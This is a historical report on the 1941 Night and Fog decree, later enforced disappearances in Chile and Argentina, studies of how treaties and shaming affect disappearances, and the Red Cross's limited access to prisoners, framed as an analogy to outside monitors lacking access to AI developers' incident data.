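# Hidden outcomes and outside monitoring: the Night and Fog decree and AI developers' incident data

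## What the Night and Fog decree ordered

The Night and Fog decree (*Nacht-und-Nebel-Erlass*) was a secret order Adolf Hitler issued on 7 December 1941 for German-occupied Western Europe. German forces used it to seize civilians they suspected of resistance and take them to Germany. German officials then refused to tell anyone outside what had happened to them. The name comes from a German idiom for something done secretly under cover of darkness. Officials shortened it to NN, and people held under the decree are called NN prisoners.

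The case raises the question of whether an authority that is known to have done something to a person can still defeat outside monitoring by concealing what happened next. A similar question now arises with AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold the incident data about those models: the logs, conversations, internal reports and counts that show what a system did and what harm followed. A regulator may hear of a harm but have no way to get those records itself. The comparison is about who holds the evidence, and it does not equate any company's guilt with that of the Nazi state.

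In this report, a coercive act is an arrest, detention or other use of force by an authority against a person. A monitor is a body, such as the Red Cross, a court or a regulator, that checks another actor's conduct against a rule. Police who seize a man with no witnesses and deny having him are hiding the event, because outsiders do not learn that anything happened. If the police admit the arrest but will not say whether the man is alive, they are hiding the outcome. A monitor then has a name, a date and somebody to ask, but whether it can learn more depends on its independent access, meaning its ability to obtain evidence without the actor's cooperation.

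### How the order came about

Resistance in the occupied West grew after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. *„Nacht- und Nebel"-Justiz* (Gruchmann, 1981) traces the decree to the case of one French woman. A German military court had sentenced her to death for helping several people escape into the unoccupied part of France. Hitler commuted the sentence to imprisonment because an execution might have made her a martyr, but he ordered that she be secretly taken to Germany and kept there in complete isolation. In September 1941 he decided that resisters should generally be treated this way. He thought that prison terms did not deter people who expected an amnesty at the end of the war, and that death sentences passed long after the act were not much more effective.

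Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, chief of the armed forces high command, passed the instruction to Rudolf Lehmann, who ran its legal department. Hitler had meant to give the prisoners to Heinrich Himmler's security police alone, but Lehmann talked Keitel into using the ordinary criminal courts instead. Gruchmann thinks Lehmann hoped to keep at least a minimum of judicial control. Roland Freisler, the state secretary at the Justice Ministry, agreed because he was competing with the police and wanted the courts to prove their worth to Hitler. Lehmann and Freisler left no record of their talks, which Freisler later said had counted as a secret matter of state.

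This bargain unintentionally created many records of a plan to make people vanish, because the plan now ran through prosecutors, judges, prison governors and ministry clerks, all of whom kept files.

### The text

The decree, translated in ibiblio's *Hitler on Punishment of Offenders in Occupied Territory, December 7, 1941* (1996), has five paragraphs. Paragraph I makes death the proper penalty, in principle, for offences that endanger the security or readiness of the occupying power. Under paragraph II, German courts in the occupied countries were to try such offences only if a death sentence was probable and if trial and execution could follow very quickly. Otherwise the offenders, or "at least the principal offenders", were to be taken to Germany.

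An implementing order of the same date defined "a very short time" as one week from the arrest. According to Gruchmann, it also ruled out a local trial where an execution would cause political trouble, or where a woman faced death for anything other than murder or irregular fighting. A second order, in April 1942, relaxed the limit by counting the week from the commander's decision to hold a trial. Whether a suspect was tried locally or taken to Germany therefore depended on how quickly the case could be handled. If a prisoner was quickly executed in the occupied country, the family at least knew of the death, but they knew nothing about a prisoner who was taken to Germany.

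Paragraph III matters most here. If German or foreign authorities inquired about the prisoners, officials were to reply that "they were arrested, but that the proceedings do not allow any further information". An official who followed the decree therefore confirmed the arrest but did not disclose the place of detention, the charge, the verdict or whether the prisoner had died. The reason he gave was a routine one that any court might give about a pending case.

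The decree's last two paragraphs made commanders personally responsible for obeying it and let Keitel decide where it applied. The decree took effect on 29 December 1941 in Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and occupied France.

The officials who ran the system understood that they were hiding the outcome. Gruchmann reports that at a meeting in October 1942, a representative of the high command told the Justice Ministry that only the later fate of the accused had to be secret, not their removal to Germany. He was arguing that the ministry could safely send home people who had turned out to be innocent, but the argument failed, for reasons given below.

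Officials sometimes went beyond the formula. That same month a Cologne lawyer applied to defend sixteen French prisoners, whom he listed by name. The senior prosecutor at the Cologne court saw that either granting or refusing the request would reveal that the court had a case against the prisoners. He proposed to reply that he was not allowed to check or say whether any such case existed, and the ministry approved. The authorities still admitted the arrests but now hid the trial as well. Hiding an outcome and hiding an event overlap here because the outcome of an arrest is a series of later events, such as a transfer, a trial or an execution, and an authority that withholds the outcome is usually concealing each of them.

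### How officials kept the secret

Keitel sent the decree to the Justice Ministry on 12 December 1941 with a covering letter. The judgment reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume III, Page 1033* quotes his explanation that "efficient and enduring intimidation" required either the death penalty or measures that left relatives and the population ignorant of the prisoner's fate. Writers on the decree often credit Keitel with a further letter of February 1942, which promised that prisoners would vanish without a trace and forbade any information about their whereabouts. The directive of 2 February 1942 that Gruchmann describes was signed instead by Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of military intelligence. It brought the Gestapo, the secret state police, into the transport of prisoners and warned intelligence officers to gather their proof before making an arrest,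 because an arrest would lead to either a conviction within eight days or removal to Germany, and both ended the local investigation.

The rules inside the camps appear in a document that American prosecutors later filed as Exhibit 310 in the trial of Nazi jurists known as the Justice Case. The international lawyer Schabas (2017) quotes it in *Defining enforced disappearance as a crime against humanity*. Prisoners could not write letters or receive letters, parcels or visits. Camp staff were to give no information about them to any outside agency. If a prisoner died, the relatives were not to be told "until further notice". Schabas thinks the document is a version of the decree meant to be shown to prisoners. Gruchmann describes it as a letter from SS headquarters to the camp commandants, dated 18 August 1942, as does Huhle in *Noche y niebla*. Their account fits the wording better, since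 these are instructions to jailers.

If a prison sent a parcel back, the sender could guess that the prisoner was, or had been, held there. In May 1944 the Justice Ministry therefore told its prisons to stop refusing letters, parcels and requests for visits, and to forward all of them to Berlin unanswered.

According to Gruchmann, special criminal courts (*Sondergerichte*) held the trials. The court in Cologne heard cases from France, Essen those from Belgium and northern France, and Kiel those from Norway. Later, as Allied bombing spread, courts in Breslau and Oppeln in the east heard cases. From October 1942 the People's Court in Berlin, the regime's highest political court, also took some. The judges excluded the public. They could hear a foreign witness only with the consent of the prosecutor, who had to ask the ministry, because a witness who went home might talk. The presiding judge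 at Essen reported that in one case the court had no legally usable evidence and did not adjourn to look for any because the matter seemed too minor.

From December 1942 the ministry also barred NN prisoners from choosing their own counsel, so that defence lawyers could not pass information out. At Essen the court appointed lawyers whom the local Nazi Party's legal office had named, military intelligence had vetted and the chief prosecutor had personally sworn to secrecy. According to the judgment in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for NMT 3*, Wilhelm von Ammon, the ministry official in charge of NN cases, found it "rather awkward" that defendants learned the details of the charges only during the trial.

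In October 1942 the Justice Ministry and Himmler's Reich Security Main Office agreed that the police would hold prisoners until the end of the war even if prosecutors could not charge them, the courts had acquitted them, or they had finished a short sentence. A released prisoner could have gone home and told everyone what had happened, which would have ended the uncertainty. For the same reason, accomplices from neutral countries such as Switzerland or Sweden were to be tried separately, so that they would not learn what became of the others. If a separate trial was impossible, the full NN rules applied to them too. In June 1943 Werner Hülle, of the high command's legal department, wrote that the accused, including innocent people who had already glimpsed the procedure, ended either under the guillotine or in a concentration camp for the rest of the war.

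The courts, which Lehmann had brought in as a check, lacked basic information about the prisoners. In March 1942 the Cologne prosecutor and presiding judge complained that nobody had told them, in a single case, which prison held the people they were supposed to try. The ministry noted that it did not know either. Gruchmann describes a worse case, in which the People's Court wanted to try a Polish Jewish woman who had been living in Paris. The Gestapo announced in January 1943 that it would deliver her. In February the prosecutor asked the Gestapo office at Kattowitz to move her from Auschwitz to a women's prison in Berlin, and the camp command replied that she had died in Auschwitz on 7 December 1942. The court then closed her case because she was dead. The judges and prosecutors had formal authority over her, but everything they knew about her came from the police who held her.

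The arrangement with the courts ended in 1944. On 30 July Hitler issued a "Terror and Sabotage" decree. Under it, suspects whom German forces did not execute on the spot went straight to the security police, according to *Night and Fog Decree*, an encyclopedia entry by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). The Justice Ministry handed its remaining NN prisoners to the Gestapo for transfer to concentration camps. Huhle writes that about 1,500 arrived at one of these camps, Gross-Rosen in Silesia, late that year. In the chaos of the last months of the war, the camps largely stopped treating NN prisoners as a separate group.

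### How many people

The exact total is unknown. The most precise figure cited is at least 6,639 arrests by 30 April 1944. USHMM gives about 7,000, nearly 5,000 of them in France. Huhle also gives about 7,000 and credits the estimate to Gruchmann, but the page he cites is about the rules on foreign evidence and doesn't contain that number. Later in the same essay, Huhle writes of "almost 10,000" NN prisoners without explaining how he reached that figure, though he does argue that the true number could be well above 7,000.

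The court files are more reliable, though limited in what they cover. Gruchmann's figures show 593 accused in May 1942, before prosecutors had brought any charges. The number rose to 2,349 that November and 5,240 by 1 November 1943, when the courts had passed judgment on only 1,230 of them. Gruchmann's separate counts for Cologne, Essen and Kiel on 1 September 1942 add up to 1,456, the same total given for that day in a note by von Ammon cited in the Justice Case judgment.

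These figures, however, count only people whom the police passed on to the courts, and the police did not pass on everyone. The Gestapo carried the files as well as the prisoners, so it could decide which cases the prosecutors saw. In the Netherlands, German courts tried only the ringleaders and the Gestapo kept the rest, a practice the high command discovered in 1943. Hülle explained his own department's ignorance by saying that offenders vanished from its sight too once it had handed them over. The figure of 6,639 is therefore best read as a minimum, and 10,000 is possible but unsupported. The gap between the two figures has the same cause as the families' ignorance, because only the police were in a position to count and they had no reason to share the count.

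### What the Nuremberg tribunals held

The International Military Tribunal, where the four main Allied powers tried the regime's leading figures, gave judgment on 30 September and 1 October 1946. It treated the decree as part of a "systematic rule of violence, brutality, and terror" in the occupied territories. The judges noted that families heard nothing even when a prisoner died awaiting trial, and found that the purpose was to create anxiety. They ruled that the decree was a war crime. As Schabas points out, they did not decide whether it was also a crime against humanity, because the prosecution had not charged it as one.

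An American tribunal took that further step in the Justice Case, which tried Justice Ministry officials, prosecutors and judges. Its judgment of December 1947 held that the secret procedure "constituted a war crime and a crime against humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Library's transcript. The tribunal convicted von Ammon, his superior Wolfgang Mettgenberg and Ernst Lautz, the chief prosecutor at the People's Court, among others. Lehmann was convicted in 1948, in a separate trial of the high command.

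In the passage that Schabas quotes, the judges in the Justice Case called it inhumane treatment to hold prisoners without any contact with family or friends. They said that the relatives at home had suffered this treatment too, in "constant distress of mind". On this view, cruelty could be mental as well as physical, and withholding the outcome from a prisoner's family was a wrong in its own right, even if he was alive and tolerably fed in a German prison.

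The tribunals could reach these findings because the Allies had captured the paperwork. The prosecution in the Justice Case submitted a 1,942-page document listing many hundreds of death sentences. The judges worked out from it that von Ammon had reported on NN death sentences twenty-four times between January and November 1944, and that the sentences had averaged more than one every three days. The decree affected a small group by the standards of Nazi crime, but Huhle thinks it took up a disproportionate share of the Nuremberg proceedings because those who issued it had written down what they wanted and why, which was seldom true of the killing in the camps.

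Even so, the tribunal called the captured documents fragmentary and said that they did not give a complete picture of von Ammon's activity. An air raid on Berlin in November 1943 had burned nearly all the NN files in the office of the People's Court prosecutor. The judges also made mistakes. The 1946 judgment describes the security police as trying the prisoners, but Gruchmann shows that the Justice Ministry's courts did so. The Justice Case judgment wrongly extends the decree to Bohemia, Moravia and occupied Ukraine. Gruchmann attributes this error to a distribution list that included the German commanders there, who had received copies for information only. These mistakes do not affect the verdicts, but they show how much the judges depended on whatever paper had survived. No monitor had seen those files while the system was running, and the Allies obtained them only by defeating the state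 that kept them.

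## Whether outcomes are hidden to frighten or to escape scrutiny

An authority may hide what became of a prisoner to frighten the people left behind, who must then notice that he is gone and that nobody will tell them where. Or it may want to keep evidence from courts, journalists and foreign governments, in which case it does best if nobody notices the disappearance. The Night and Fog decree is a good precedent for evading oversight only if the officials who wrote it intended that, and most of what they wrote about its purpose concerns fear.

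A government can hide outcomes to frighten one audience and to escape scrutiny by another. People in a street may watch soldiers take a student away while diplomats abroad hear that no such person is in custody. This is now called enforced disappearance, in which a state detains someone, or consents to the detention, and then refuses to admit it or to say what became of the person. Aguilar and Kovras (2018), in *Explaining disappearances as a tool of political terror*, think that those who abduct and secretly kill their opponents want to get rid of an enemy, spread terror and avoid criminal charges.

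### What the decree's authors wanted

In his covering letter of December 1941, Keitel called for lasting intimidation and named the relatives' ignorance as one way to achieve it. Charles Dubost, a French prosecutor at the main Nuremberg trial, read out a similar passage, which Schabas reproduces. According to that passage, even life imprisonment was "a sign of weakness", and only death or ignorance of the prisoner's fate would have a real effect on the local population.

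Lehmann, the head of the armed forces' legal department, testified in the Justice Case about the origin of the policy. Early in October 1941 he received a long handwritten letter in which Keitel passed on Hitler's instructions. By Lehmann's account, Hitler considered the French resistance a tremendous danger to German troops and wanted to use secret removal to Germany to deter people whom prison sentences had not deterred.

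Lehmann had good reason to blame Hitler for the idea, since he had drafted the decree himself and was later convicted for it. But his account of its purpose matches what officials wrote to one another during the war, when they were not preparing for a trial. In its August 1942 letter to the camp commandants, the SS said the decree was meant to keep relatives, friends and acquaintances uncertain. The judges in the Justice Case also concluded that the authorities had set out to create "constant fear and anxiety" among families and friends, and that mental cruelty was the decree's "express purpose".

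The prosecutors in that trial had alleged in their indictment of January 1947 that the secrecy served a "dual purpose": it terrorised relatives and associates, and it barred recourse to "any evidence, witnesses, or counsel for defense". The Justice Ministry did cut defendants off in this way. But the files that Gruchmann describes suggest that its officials weakened the defence, through their rules on foreign witnesses and defence lawyers, in order to protect the secret, not the other way round.

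Even if the prosecutors were right about the motive, the scrutiny they had in mind was a defendant's challenge in a German court. In that charge, they did not allege that the ministry was hiding prisoners from a foreign government or the Red Cross.

Officials also sometimes wanted less attention because they worried about how the French or the Belgians would react, rather than to frighten people or to keep an outside body from finding something. Hitler spared the Frenchwoman who might have become a martyr, and the implementing order kept politically awkward executions out of the occupied countries.

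### Whether the secrecy worked as a threat

Huhle argues that the secret leaked and probably frightened people little more than everything else the occupiers did. His best witness on the leaks is Floris Bakels, a Dutch lawyer and resistance member whom the Germans arrested in April 1942. A German military court at Utrecht tried his group that November and sentenced twenty-one members to death. The court set aside the cases of Bakels and ten others, who went back to SS custody, and most of them became NN prisoners in concentration camps. While Bakels was still in prison at Utrecht in 1943, his wife visited him, and he and other prisoners received small parcels from home.

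In July 1943 the SS moved Bakels to Natzweiler, a camp in Alsace that held many NN prisoners. There he received a document signed by Arthur Seyss-Inquart, the head of the German administration in the Netherlands, informing him that he had been struck off the list of practising lawyers. In June 1944 a parcel from Mennonites in the Netherlands reached the Dutch NN prisoners, with the sender's address on it. Bakels's wife also got one through. Guards stole from the parcels, but people at home evidently knew that these prisoners existed and how to reach them.

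The parcels are better evidence than the visit, because the visit took place before Bakels left the Netherlands. His case may also be unusual. The SS in the Netherlands routinely ignored the decree's procedure, and Bakels thought that the Dutch at Natzweiler fared much better than the French, whom the guards worked to death within weeks. Arne Brun Lie, a Norwegian whom the Germans arrested at sixteen, remembered the commandant of the same camp telling new arrivals that they were already dead.

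Huhle also blames the bureaucracy. Moving prisoners between courts, prisons and camps took many transports, and staff often housed them with other inmates who could see and talk to them. Himmler had agreed, as a concession to the army and the Justice Ministry, that NN prisoners in the camps must remain traceable, alive or dead. The state therefore had to keep track of each prisoner while telling the families nothing, and every clerk who helped do this learned something about where prisoners were.

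Huhle finds it hard to see why secret removals would have frightened people more than the mass death sentences, torture and shootings without trial that they knew about. He thinks much of the force of Nazi terror came from people knowing about it. It is also unclear how many people outside the German authorities had heard of the decree during the war. Those who had not could only infer it from neighbours who did not come back, and millions of other deportees, including Anne Frank, also left for destinations their friends could only guess at. Huhle calls the decree a special experiment in deterrence, which the regime merged back into the ordinary camp system after it had shown little effect.

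Huhle supports this with Hülle's letter of June 1943, written when Hülle was considering whether to give up the trials in Germany and leave the prisoners with the police, as already happened in the Netherlands. Hülle observed that neither the guillotine nor the camp helped to intimidate the occupied population, because neither punishment took place in front of it. Huhle takes this as an admission that deterrence by secrecy had failed, but it reads more naturally as a doubt about the courts. If nobody in Brussels or Paris could see whether a man had been tried, trying him added nothing to the fear, though his absence might still have frightened people.

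The decree's effect on resistance therefore remains unproven in either direction. Huhle argues from plausibility and does not compare attacks on German forces before and after December 1941. The families' distress is much better established, since the tribunals found it to be real, but it does not show that resistance declined.

### Governments that feared an investigation

The argument that later governments hid prisoners to escape monitors is based largely on Latin America in the 1970s. Aguilar and Kovras compare Chile and Argentina with Greece, where army officers also seized power in the name of fighting communism. They trace events in all three countries and use truth commission reports to plot disappearances over time in Chile and Argentina. They do not run a regression, so they report no statistical effect size.

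The Greek officers, who ruled from 1967 to 1974, relied on torture and are not known to have made anyone disappear. They did not expect anyone abroad to hold them to account. A few days after the coup, Stylianos Pattakos, one of its leaders, compared the Council of Europe's effect on his country to that of "a mosquito on the horns of an ox". By the regime's second year, Amnesty International had sent a team to document torture, and the officers had let it in. The Council's human rights commission later condemned the regime, which left the Council in 1969 to avoid expulsion. After the regime fell, Greek courts convicted more than a dozen officers, and the monitors' records were crucial evidence.

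In Chile, where the army took power in September 1973, official inquiries have counted 1,110 disappeared people. About 95 per cent of them disappeared between 1973 and 1976, including 631 in the first three months. In Argentina, most disappearances happened in the first couple of years after the 1976 coup. Aguilar and Kovras argue that officers in both countries had learned to leave no body, because without one there would be little to prosecute.

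Some of the people involved said much the same. Osvaldo Romo, an agent of the Chilean secret police, explained that without bodies in cemeteries "you don't have anything", and described cutting off fingers and toes so nobody could identify the dead. The anthropologist Antonius Robben, whom Aguilar and Kovras quote, writes that Argentine commanders knew they would one day have to hand power to civilians and wanted to make trials impossible. They had also seen how much the public executions in Chile damaged General Pinochet's reputation abroad. No such statements about avoiding investigators survive from the men who drafted the Night and Fog decree, who were not planning to lose power.

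The dates fit Argentina better than Chile. The Greek trials took place after 1974, by which time more than half of Chile's disappearances had already happened. Chilean officers could have drawn a lesson from the condemnation of Greece in the late 1960s, but not from the convictions. Aguilar and Kovras also offer a rival explanation. French officers had used secret detention and killing in Algeria, where an estimated 3,000 people disappeared during the Battle of Algiers, and some of them later taught their methods to Latin American soldiers. The Greek officers may have been trained differently.

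But the French method was also partly a response to scrutiny. Roger Trinquier, the officer who set it out in a 1961 book, complained of a "violent press campaign" to make the army obey peacetime law. Scrutiny may therefore have shaped the technique long before any Chilean or Argentine officer adopted it.

The secrecy worked at first. Stefanie Grant, Amnesty's head of research in the 1970s, recalled that the organisation knew how to campaign for a named person in a named prison, but not for someone whom the government denied holding. Its researchers gradually learned to document patterns of absence, and within a few years disappearances in Chile and Argentina had fallen sharply. Aguilar and Kovras credit the monitors with part of the fall and attribute the rest to the regimes' growing security, since rulers who have crushed their opponents have less need to abduct them. The two causes are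 hard to separate because both operated in the same years. Despite the secrecy, courts in both countries convicted many of the officers in later decades.

Officials applying the German decree confirmed an arrest but refused to say what followed. The Latin American governments usually denied holding the person at all, so they were trying to hide the arrest as well as its outcome. A government worried about evidence would be expected to do this, because admitting the arrest gives investigators somewhere to start. This difference between the German and Latin American practices affects what the comparison can show.

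### Treaties, shaming and a change of method

If governments hide prisoners to escape scrutiny, more scrutiny might lead them to hide more prisoners. Caroline Payne and Rodwan Abouharb tested this in a 2015 article by comparing members and non-members of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that guarantees liberty and security of the person and subjects its members to United Nations monitoring. Abouharb writes in The Conversation that members were more likely to switch from killing opponents openly to making them disappear, though he does not say how much more likely. He argues that membership gives governments more to lose from an obvious killing, while a disappearance lets them deny involvement and still boast that recorded killings have fallen.

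Jacqueline DeMeritt, Courtenay Conrad and Christopher Fariss found something similar in 2014 for public criticism, which political scientists call shaming. Aguilar and Kovras quote their finding that disappearances in a country increase the year after the United Nations shames it for torture, but give no figure for the increase. The proposed explanation is that a torture victim who disappears cannot show anyone his injuries.

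A third study gives a better idea of the size of such effects. In 2013 the political scientist Yonatan Lupu found that members of the Covenant had better records on several civil liberties but worse ones on disappearances. He tentatively suggested that governments were replacing milder repression with methods that left less evidence. Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020), in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*, re-ran his analysis on 2,155 country-years (each is one country's record for one year). Scores run from 0 for frequent violations to 2 for none reported. Members scored 0.06 higher on freedom of association and 0.05 lower on disappearances. A gap of 0.05 is equivalent to one member in twenty scoring one point lower, so even at face value the effect is small.

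Two opposite changes also do not prove that one caused the other. For governments to be switching, the treaty must first improve freedom of association, and that improvement must then lead them to make more people disappear. The treaty could also affect disappearances by some other route, such as an angry reaction to foreign criticism. Strezhnev and colleagues set this out as a sum:

total effect on disappearances = direct effect of the treaty + (effect of the treaty on association × effect of association on disappearances)

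Lupu's regressions estimate the total and the effect on association but not the other two quantities, and any number of combinations of those two would fit. The simplest assumption is that the direct effect is zero. Dividing −0.05 by 0.06 then suggests that a one-point gain in freedom of association lowers the score on disappearances by roughly 0.8 of a point. But when Strezhnev and colleagues estimated this relationship properly, they got a p-value of 0.177, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 18 per cent of the time.

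They then repeated the calculation for a range of assumed direct effects, subtracting each from the disappearance score before estimating the rest. Clear evidence of switching appeared only if they assumed that the treaty's direct effect was to reduce disappearances by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is larger than its effect on freedom of association. Lupu's theory makes such a large effect unlikely, because he expected courts to have more trouble enforcing the treaty against abuses that are hard to prove.

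This does not refute Payne and Abouharb. Strezhnev and colleagues tested for a switch from restricting association to disappearances, not from killings to disappearances, and they accept that their method loses some statistical power. Lupu found no significant link between membership and killings, which counts against the view that members kill less openly and hide more. Still, if only a minority of countries switched, an average across countries could fail to show it.

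Strezhnev and colleagues also re-examined a 2008 study in which Emilie Hafner-Burton suggested that governments sometimes offset improvements in political rights with more violence. They looked at the effect of Amnesty's reports and press releases on political rights and on a combined score for killing, torture, imprisonment and disappearance. They found no significant improvement in political rights, and the apparent increase in violence was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for three previous years of abuse instead of one.

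This selection problem affects the other studies too. The United Nations and Amnesty criticise governments whose conduct is bad or getting worse, so a rise in disappearances after criticism may only continue the trend that prompted it. Treaty members may also differ from non-members in ways that researchers cannot measure, such as how threatened their rulers feel. Lupu controlled for factors including democracy, judicial independence, war, income and population, but could not control for dictators' plans, which no database records.

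### Counting what governments hide

All these statistics depend on somebody reporting a disappearance. The scores Lupu used come from a project that converts the annual human rights reports of Amnesty and the US State Department into numbers. A government that hid all its victims would receive the top score. If joining a treaty brings more investigators and encourages families to come forward, the country's score can get worse while the number of victims stays the same or falls. Since Abouharb himself says that membership invites closer scrutiny, some of the apparent switch to disappearances could be better reporting.

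Counts of the disappeared can also be too low. Chile's first truth commission counted 979 disappeared people in the early 1990s, and later inquiries added 131 more, an increase of 13 per cent. Those inquiries took place after the regime had fallen, when witnesses could speak more freely. Counts made while a government is still hiding people presumably miss many more.

Global totals have the same weakness. In September 2017 a United Nations working group on disappearances had 45,120 active cases from 91 states, but it has collected cases only since 1980 and can count only those reported to it. Huhle thinks that people associate the crime with Latin America because victims' families there organised and publicised it, and that far more people may have vanished uncounted in countries such as Iraq and Indonesia.

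Researchers disagree about whether disappearances have become more common in recent years. Abouharb reports that the number of countries with at least fifty disappearances a year rose from 12 in 2012 to 19 in 2015. Aguilar and Kovras, writing at about the same time, say that disappearances have declined over the past twenty years, at least outside wars. Both could be right if wars account for the recent rise, but part of the disagreement may reflect who was reporting and where.

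There is also evidence that monitoring reduces abuse overall. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* argues that researchers should look at how closely outsiders are watching, because the threat of exposure may deter a government before anyone has to shame it. It describes a study of monitoring around the world from 1976 to 2017, in which about 85 per cent of countries improved significantly as monitoring intensified. In many of them, the chance of new abuses fell by 30 per cent. These figures cover physical abuse in general, so some governments could still have moved from torture to disappearances. It is also unclear how much of the improvement monitoring caused, since a government that is becoming less violent may let more monitors in.

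The statements of the Chilean and Argentine perpetrators are more convincing than any of the regressions. They show that some governments hid people to avoid prosecution. There is no proof that treaties and public criticism regularly lead governments to do this, and on the evidence so far the average effect is probably small.

### How far the decree is a precedent

On Aguilar and Kovras's own account, Nazi Germany is a poor example of a state hiding its acts from monitors. They argue that totalitarian rulers who do not depend on foreign support have little reason to conceal repression and gain from violence that everyone can see and attribute to them. In December 1941 Germany controlled most of Europe and no international court could try its leaders, so it did not need to hide French prisoners to avoid a trial.

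Later law nonetheless defines enforced disappearance by an intention to escape the law. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court, which Schabas quotes, covers both a refusal to admit a detention and a refusal to reveal the person's fate. It requires an intention to remove the victim from the protection of the law "for a prolonged period of time", but not an intention to frighten anyone. Writers who call the decree the origin of enforced disappearance are right that the acts are much the same, but Keitel's stated purpose differs from the one in the modern definition. Huhle suggests that the Latin American dictatorships were the first to carry out consistently what the decree had only set out on paper.

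Argentina is better evidence than Nazi Germany that powerful organisations hide outcomes to escape oversight. It is also the better comparison for AI developers, since a company gains nothing by withholding records to frighten its users. The Night and Fog decree can still be evidence about the effects of hiding outcomes, because a refusal to answer may leave a monitor helpless even if the officials who refused were not thinking about monitors.

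## What kept the Red Cross from acting: law, access or information

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private committee of Swiss citizens in Geneva, had more reason than any other outside body to ask about NN prisoners, but it obtained almost nothing for them. Its main work was protecting wounded and captured soldiers. To hold a government to account, a monitor needs a rule that covers the victims, access to them, and knowledge of what has happened to them. The ICRC was short of all three for civilians in occupied Europe, so its failure does not by itself show that secrecy was what put the prisoners beyond the reach of the treaties.

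### The law in 1941

The 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war gave captured soldiers detailed protections. A captor had to report captures through an official information bureau, and a prisoner could send his family a postcard within a week of reaching a camp. A neutral state, known as a protecting power, looked after each side's captured men. Its representatives could enter any place where prisoners of war were interned and, as a rule, talk to them without witnesses. The ICRC had weaker rights. It could run a central agency that collected and passed on news of prisoners, but it needed the consent of the governments concerned for its other work for them, including visits.

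The law protected civilians under occupation but did not provide for outside monitoring. Article 46 of the 1907 Hague Regulations required an occupying army to respect "family honour and rights" and people's lives. Taking a man abroad and refusing to tell his wife whether he is alive is hard to reconcile with that duty, and the Nuremberg judges treated the decree as a war crime. Finucane (2010), in *Enforced Disappearance as a Crime Under International Law*, traces the criminal ban on disappearances to the laws of war and rejects the usual view that it grew out of human rights treaties written after the Latin American cases. But the Regulations did not require an occupier to register arrested civilians or let them write home, and they gave no outside body the right to inspect the places where those civilians were held.

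A Red Cross conference in Tokyo had approved a draft treaty in 1934 that would have filled part of this gap. According to Fletcher's introduction to *The Red Cross and the Holocaust*, the historian Jean-Claude Favez's study of the ICRC's archives, the draft covered both enemy civilians detained when war broke out and people whom an occupying army held hostage. Governments had not ratified it by 1939.

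The ICRC later emphasised this. Cornelio Sommaruga, its president, replied to Favez in 1988 that if the ICRC had secured even provisional adoption of the draft in time, it would have had the legal authority to act for Jews who held foreign passports. Folke Bernadotte, vice-president of the Swedish Red Cross, wrote more broadly in *Instead of arms* that no neutral organisation had any control over the concentration camps because no treaty covered interned civilians.

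But the ICRC had often worked without a treaty. Its delegates first visited political detainees during the civil wars in Hungary and Russia, according to the ICRC's *Otages et détenus politiques*. In the 1930s Bolivia and Paraguay let them into prisoner-of-war camps, although the ICRC notes that neither country had signed the 1929 Convention. The committee's own statutes allowed it to take any humanitarian initiative in keeping with its traditional role. In 1940 its president, Max Huber, told German journalists that its lack of rights was "perhaps the secret of our organisation's strength". Farré (2012) quotes the speech in *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)* and argues that, contrary to common belief, the law did not strictly limit what the ICRC did.

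### Prisoners of war as a comparison

Comparing prisoners of war with deported civilians provides a rough natural experiment, because the ICRC dealt with the same German government about both. ICRC delegates entered three camps for Polish prisoners of war between 23 and 26 September 1939, according to the ICRC's *El CICR y la Segunda Guerra Mundial* (1998), and visits continued throughout the war. In a postwar leaflet, the ICRC counted 11,000 visits to prisoner-of-war and civilian internment camps. Arolsen Archives' *The powerlessness of the ICRC during the Nazi period* gives 12,750 as the number of camps. The ICRC's own figure is safer, but it counts visits, so the number of separate camps must have been lower if delegates returned to any of them.

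The same delegates had no access to prisoners in the concentration camps until the last weeks of the war, apart from a few visits that the authorities arranged. Two other groups complicate the idea that the treaty alone explains why delegates had more access to prisoners of war than to camp inmates.

| Group in German hands | Treaty protection | What the other side could offer in return | Access for ICRC delegates |
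|---|---|---|---|
| Western Allied prisoners of war | 1929 Convention | Visits to German prisoners of war | Regular visits |
| Enemy civilians interned because of their nationality | None, only an agreement made in 1939 | The same treatment for interned Germans | Visits on the same terms as prisoners of war |
| Soviet prisoners of war | None that bound Germany towards the Soviet Union, which had not joined the 1929 Convention | Nothing, because Moscow refused all visits | None |
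| NN prisoners and other foreigners in concentration camps | Article 46 of the Hague Regulations, with no monitor | Little until late 1944 | None to the prisoners themselves until April 1945, apart from a few arranged visits |

Interned enemy civilians, such as French nationals who were in Germany when war broke out, are the most useful case because no treaty protected them, yet ICRC delegates still gained access to them. In the autumn of 1939 the ICRC persuaded Germany, and then France and Britain, to treat them like prisoners of war. About 170,000 people on both sides benefited.

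Germany captured some five million Soviet soldiers. Germany and the Soviet Union both agreed to apply the principles of the 1929 Convention, but the only list of names the ICRC received from either side, in August 1941, covered just 300 Soviet prisoners. Germany refused to admit delegates unless they could also visit German prisoners in the Soviet Union. The Allies would send food only if someone could check who received it, so without visits the prisoners got no relief either.

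Access therefore depended more on reciprocity than on the law. Germany admitted inspectors where it wanted its own people to be visited in return. It may also have wanted to keep witnesses away from Soviet prisoners, who were dying in large numbers. NN prisoners differed from ordinary internees because the army regarded them as a threat to its troops. Still, the case of the interned civilians shows that the ICRC could gain access without a treaty.

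A treaty does not guarantee access either. Russia and Ukraine are both bound by the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which give the ICRC a right to visit prisoners of war. Yet Swissinfo's *Red Cross visits more POWs held by Russia and Ukraine* reports that the ICRC described its access in the first months after the 2022 invasion as "sporadic".

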